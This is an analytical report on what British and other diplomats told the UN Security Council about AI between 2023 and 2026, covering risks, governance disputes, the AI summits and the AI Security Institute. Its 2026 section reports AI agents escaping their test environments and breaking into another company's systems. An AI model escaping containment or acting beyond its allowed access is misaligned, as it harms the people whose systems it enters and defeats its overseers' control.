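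The United States and China both reported that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed at their November meeting that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the other three permanent members mentioned the subject, although all three have nuclear arsenals and the UK already had a similar policy for its own weapons.

Kariuki described the dangers in one general sentence about escalation and harm, which made his account among the least specific of the morning. Diplomatic tact may explain why he avoided mentioning Gaza, but it is a poor explanation for why he left out cyberattacks and disinformation, which the United States and France both named.

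### Who sets the rules, and who benefits?

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI was "not a cake to be divided among a small group of people". He opposed rules that a few countries wrote and imposed on the rest. He also opposed "discriminatory barriers" based on ideology, by which he probably meant American restrictions on technology exports. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

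Blinken had described a process much like the one Fu objected to. The United States first secured voluntary commitments from leading American companies. The Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies, then expanded these under Japan's leadership into a code of conduct for developers around the world. Blinken said that the United States, as home to the leading technology companies, had a responsibility to influence how AI evolved. A small group can act faster than the whole UN, and these companies were building the most capable systems, but most countries had no part in writing a code meant to apply everywhere. This objection is weaker against the American resolution in the General Assembly, because every member state had a chance to oppose it and none did.

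Nebenzia complained of double standards. He said the same resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", yet on 11 December the United States had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies, including NtechLab, which makes facial recognition software. He did not discuss the American reasons for the listing. He also accused Washington, London and Brussels of plundering other countries' gold and currency reserves. He described the UN as a counterweight to "non-inclusive formats" and ad hoc coalitions. Those terms could cover several of the initiatives Kariuki had just welcomed, including the US-led Political Declaration.

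Developing countries were more interested in resources and a say in decisions. Sierra Leone and Guyana supported a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General's advisory body. Guyana's ambassador said the fund would be critical for small developing states, which might otherwise gain nothing from AI. Sierra Leone's representative argued that technology transfer was not enough, because countries also needed local experts, regulators and laws to manage the risks. Algeria wanted developing countries to be "equal architects" of international arrangements for AI security.

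Kariuki tried to stay on good terms with all sides. He praised both the American and Chinese resolutions and noted that both had passed by consensus, whereas Fu cited only the Chinese one and Japan only the American one. The UK was also the only member to say how much its own help was worth, citing the £58 million for African research.

This offer was more concrete than the global fund, which did not yet exist. Neither Sierra Leone nor Guyana suggested how large the fund should be or who should pay for it. But the offer did not meet the request for a global fund. A donor chooses the recipients of its own programme, whereas a global fund could give poorer countries a say in how to spend the money and include countries outside the donor's chosen region. Guyana, for example, is in South America and would gain nothing from a scheme for six African countries. Kariuki did not mention the fund or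 say whether developing countries should have more influence over the rules.

### How far the speeches can be compared

The meeting was more a series of prepared statements than a debate. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) counts 19 speakers and 15,606 words in about two hours and twelve minutes, or roughly 820 words per speaker. Kariuki spoke before Nebenzia attacked London and before Guyana asked for a global fund, so we cannot infer anything about British policy from his not answering them.

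Small differences in wording are also unreliable evidence. Six members spoke in languages other than English, and the record gives their speeches in translation. Even speeches prepared in English can differ slightly from the record. Malta's prepared text, *Security Council briefing on Artificial Intelligence* (Frazier, 2024), refers to "the GA resolution on AI capacity", while the record gives the resolution's number and full title, which editors may well have supplied. Such changes do not alter Malta's position, but they are a reason to compare members' main proposals rather than their exact phrases.

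A government's explicit position is better evidence of its policy than its silence. Russia called rules for AI weapons premature in 2024 and was still resisting them in 2026. South Korea asked nothing of the Council in December 2024, but according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it planned a high-level debate on AI there for 24 September 2025, which its president would chair. The UK's silence about the Council's role could also have been temporary. Its failure to ask for binding rules is more informative, because it has since stayed out of two joint calls to negotiate them.

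## What Woodward and other British speakers told the Council about AI

British representatives addressed members of the Security Council about AI at least seven times between July 2023 and September 2026. They described much the same benefits throughout, especially early warning of conflict and better-informed peacekeeping, but the dangers they named varied far more. Of the speeches that the UK government or the UN published, Kariuki's in December 2024 was the least specific about danger.

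| Date | Speaker | Subject of the meeting | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | James Cleverly, Foreign Secretary | AI | Disinformation, weapons of mass destruction, disruption of strategic stability |
| December 2023 | Mungo Woodifield, UK spokesperson at the UN | AI and disinformation (Arria-formula meeting) | Disinformation |
| June 2024 | Barbara Woodward, Permanent Representative | Cybersecurity | Attackers manipulating AI systems |
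| 21 October 2024 | Barbara Woodward | Scientific developments | Disinformation |
| 19 December 2024 | James Kariuki, Deputy Permanent Representative | AI | Escalation and harm, in general terms |
| 24 September 2025 | David Lammy, Deputy Prime Minister | AI | Chemical and biological weapons, disinformation, miscalculation |
| 23 September 2026 | Ed Miliband, Foreign Secretary | Safety of advanced AI | Accidents |

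The first three speeches date from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. Labour took office in July 2024, between Woodward's two statements.

### The first meeting, July 2023

Kariuki was the first to explain publicly why the UK had chosen AI for its month as Council president. In an interview on 27 June 2023, published in PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, he said Britain wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI". He hoped that "inclusive international cooperation" would promote its safe and responsible use. Despite the headline, he did not propose an international body to oversee AI. He gave risks and opportunities equal weight, so the optimism of his speech eighteen months later is poor evidence of his personal outlook.

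Woodward announced the meeting to reporters on 3 July. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*, she said AI could help close the gap between developing and developed countries. She also said it was not difficult to imagine what would happen if autonomous weapons went unregulated or AI took control of nuclear weapons. Her mention of autonomous weapons is striking because the UK later held back from joint calls to negotiate rules on them. But the UN's account is an unofficial summary, and she may have had in mind regulation under existing law rather than a new treaty.

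Woodward also signed the UK's concept note, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023), which described uses of AI in much more detail than Kariuki later did. Software could monitor ceasefires in real time, make mine clearance more accurate and help mediators consult large groups of people in their own languages. The UN refugee agency's Project Jetson was already using data to forecast where people would flee. The note also mentioned situational awareness and mission planning in peace operations, two of the uses the UK later returned to in its peacekeeping research.

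The section on risks covered biological threats, cyberattacks, the design of weapons of mass destruction, and deepfakes that parties to a conflict might use to spread fear. It also mentioned experts' warnings that more general AI systems, which nobody had yet built, might endanger humanity. The UK suggested that the Council take account of AI "in relevant mandates and resolutions", which would not require a new institution or a treaty.

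Cleverly chaired the meeting on 18 July and gave the main British statement. The UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the verbatim record, lists both him and Woodward as president. China's ambassador addressed a man in the chair, but Albania's ambassador, speaking near the end, thanked "Madam President", so Woodward had evidently taken over by then. She had also announced the meeting, the Council's first on AI, and signed its concept note.

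Cleverly predicted that AI's gains to humanity would "surely be immense", according to the government's text, *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*. He gave several reasons why the subject belonged in the Council. AI could strengthen or disrupt strategic stability, and it raised moral questions about who is accountable for lethal decisions in battle. It was already changing the speed and scale of disinformation. It could also help states and non-state groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, or help others stop them.

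Cleverly set out four principles for AI:

- **Open:** it should support freedom and democracy.
- **Responsible:** it should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights.
- **Secure:** it should be safe and predictable by design, and protect property rights, privacy and national security.
- **Resilient:** the public should be able to trust it, and critical systems must have protection.

These are broad enough for most governments to accept, except perhaps the first. They do not specify what a developer or an army must do, or who would check compliance. At the same meeting, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI. Cleverly instead said the UK would build on existing organisations and hold a summit on AI safety that autumn.

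Jack Clark, a briefer and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out a practical weakness in any such plan. He said there were "no standards or even best practices" for testing the most advanced systems for misuse and safety, which left governments dependent on what companies told them. His company had an interest in how governments filled that gap, but the point was sound. Within four months the UK had set up a public body to do such testing.

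### From disinformation to cybersecurity

Woodifield spoke at the informal meeting that the United Arab Emirates and Albania convened in December 2023. In his statement, *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, he said AI made it easier, quicker and cheaper to spread false information in hundreds of languages. He was particularly concerned about 2024, when billions of people were due to vote. He repeated Cleverly's four principles almost unchanged and called for joint work by governments, companies, academics and civil society. Neither Woodward in October 2024 nor Kariuki that December used the four principles.

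Woodward's June 2024 statement on cybersecurity, *Cyber threats will present an ever greater number of risks*, covers AI as the second of three trends she thought important. She warned that attackers can exploit weaknesses in AI systems to make them behave in particular ways or to manipulate their decisions. Her remedy was to make systems "secure by design", and she cited guidelines on this that the UK had published with the United States and a group of eighteen states. She also wanted to use AI to improve cybersecurity.

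In this account, AI was the target of the attack, and she did not discuss how criminals or states might use it to attack others. The UK's 2025 submission on military AI had the same emphasis. Woodward raised disinformation in June, but she attributed it to advances in cyber technology generally and spent most of the passage answering Russian accusations against Britain.

### Woodward's statement of 21 October 2024

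Woodward gave her fullest statement on AI in her own name, *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves*, at the Swiss-convened briefing on scientific developments. She made three points in about 330 words.

She first said that the Council must stay ahead of new threats. Neurotechnology, engineering biology and AI had great potential but also created risks, especially in combination. Quantum technologies might one day break the encryption that protects humanitarian operations and other sensitive communications. Hostile actors might exploit technologies that enhance human abilities, such as exoskeletons.

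She said that governments and other groups were already using AI as a weapon, to spread false information on a large scale. The UK, she said, was responding with data-driven tools and local systems for verifying information, including through the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The summits are the weakest part of that response. Woodifield had reported only that states at Bletchley recognised an urgent need to address deceptive content, which is not a working defence against it.

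Woodward then endorsed the briefers' recommendation that the Council work more closely with scientists and systematically include scientific analysis in reports and briefings on its existing business. A report on a conflict, for example, might assess how armed groups there were using AI. The Council could act without first settling who should govern the technology.

Her second point was that many advances have both civilian and military uses. She saw a role for the Council in promoting national, regional and international rules that would allow economic growth while reducing security risks. She said researchers, developers and users should act responsibly and in line with international law, including human rights and humanitarian law. She did not say whether any new rules should be binding.

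Finally, she wanted the Council to use scientific tools in its own decisions. She gave two examples of British support for early warning: the African Union's system and the UN's Complex Risk Analytics Fund, which supports the use of data to anticipate crises. Kariuki also promised better early warning in December but gave no examples.

The same mission delivered both speeches for the same government, 59 days apart. Woodward named a current misuse of AI, referred to humanitarian law and asked the Council to change how it worked. Kariuki did none of these things, although his speech was about 50% longer. Neither a change of government nor a shortage of time can explain the difference.

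The occasion is a better explanation. Switzerland had asked members to consider how the Council could anticipate scientific change, whereas the United States, in its December concept note, invited speakers to discuss development as well. Kariuki also had things to announce, including the peacekeeping paper and the money for African research. Diplomats in the Council speak for their government, so the contrast should not be read as a disagreement between Woodward and her deputy. But the October speech does show that the UK had views on disinformation and the Council's role, and could express them briefly.

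### The summits and the AI Security Institute

The summit that Cleverly had promised took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or problems of control. The second summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024, was mainly about civilian AI, unlike the REAIM summit in Seoul that September. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi a year later.

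The summit series moved away from safety, the subject of the Bletchley meeting. The French called theirs an "Action Summit" and gave more time to investment, access and the environment. Around sixty countries signed the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the UK and the United States refused. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

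Eight weeks after Kariuki praised the summits as a sign of international cooperation, the UK, which had started them, declined to endorse the result of the latest one. Still, the reason it gave was consistent with British policy before 2025. Cleverly and Woodward had both told the Council that AI was a security problem, and the UK had created the summits to deal with the most dangerous systems.

The AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at the time of the Bletchley summit, was the UK's main practical response to the gap Clark had described. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also examine how easily users can get round a model's safeguards and research ways to keep AI under human control. The institute has often tested models before their release, but it began without a regulator's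 powers and relied on companies' cooperation.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They said it would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. If Kariuki mentioned the institute in December 2024, he would have used its old name.

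### Lammy and superintelligence, September 2025

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the next major Council debate on AI, on 24 September 2025. Guterres and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi briefed the Council, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The UK sent its Deputy Prime Minister.

In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Lammy used much stronger language than any earlier British speaker. He said that "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, "is on the horizon" and would be able to "operate, coordinate, and act on our behalf". He said diplomats, peacebuilders and terrorists already had superhuman expertise on their phones. He warned that AI could give hostile groups access to new chemical and biological weapons, spread disinformation, and lead to miscalculation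 and unintended escalation.

Lammy said AI could bring accurate logistics, analysis of public sentiment and very early warning for peacekeepers, benefits the UK government had already described in its submission that spring. He also warned that AI could increase the world's electricity consumption by as much as Japan uses, but said it could help power grids waste less.

His answer to the dangers was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI and building it safely into society. He cited the AI Security Institute, which he said had more dedicated researchers than anywhere else in the world, and the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and whose secretariat is in the UK. He welcomed the Secretary-General's report on military AI as a chance to build safeguards and reaffirm international law. But he did not ask for binding rules. Research and resilience look like a modest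 response if terrorists may soon be able to get chemical and biological weapons easily, since neither obliges a developer to withhold a dangerous system.

The American position had changed more than the British one. In December 2024, Blinken wanted the Council to set and eventually enforce norms. Nine months later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

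### Loss of control, 2026

By July 2026, British ministers had become more insistent on rules. Yvette Cooper, then Foreign Secretary, said that month that AI could be the security threat of the decade and warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*).

That month, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped the closed environments in which the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. LeCun had assured the Council in December 2024 that guardrails would keep AI under human control, but OpenAI's guardrails failed in this test.

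France convened the Council on 23 September 2026 for its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio briefed members alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

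Miliband spoke for the UK. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, 尚 and 谭 (2026) paraphrase him as saying that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must become better at preventing accidents. He said people could gain AI's enormous benefits only with regulation in place. A short paraphrase in another language is a poor guide to his exact words, and this one doesn't specify whether he meant national or international regulation. It is still clear that he made the benefits depend on regulation, whereas Kariuki in 2024 had presented them as opportunities to take up at once.

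Kratsios again spoke for the United States and told the meeting that the rapid progress of advanced AI was no reason to pause it. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China was more open to international oversight, provided it took place within the UN. The Center also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so Washington did not reject every agreement.

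The UK was trying both to work with the United States on AI and to change its mind about global rules. In his first UN speech that week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States and a centre to counter disinformation. He also promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek global AI rules. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that President Trump rejected such rules.

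Burnham went further on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said countries must urgently unite around the principle that people always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
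- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that "how far this goes is highly uncertain", including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. The letter also shows that the institute still looked beyond crime and terrorism after its change of name.

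Burnham gave the institute a larger international role. It will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries. But he was still asking companies for openness and offering independent evaluation. The government's announcement did not legally require them to submit their models for testing.

Burnham's proposals resemble those Guterres had made to the Council six days earlier, at an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. According to Xinhua, the Secretary-General asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. But he wanted countries to pursue these through the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance, while Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" in the G20.

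Sarah MacIntosh is now the UK's Permanent Representative, but the G20 plan gives the prime minister's office, rather than the mission in New York, the central role in British diplomacy on AI. The G20 is smaller than the UN and includes the countries with the most advanced AI companies, but it also works by consensus, so moving the subject there does not remove the American objection. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China. The guardrail on reporting incidents may be the easiest place to start, because those two governments have already made a deal on that subject.
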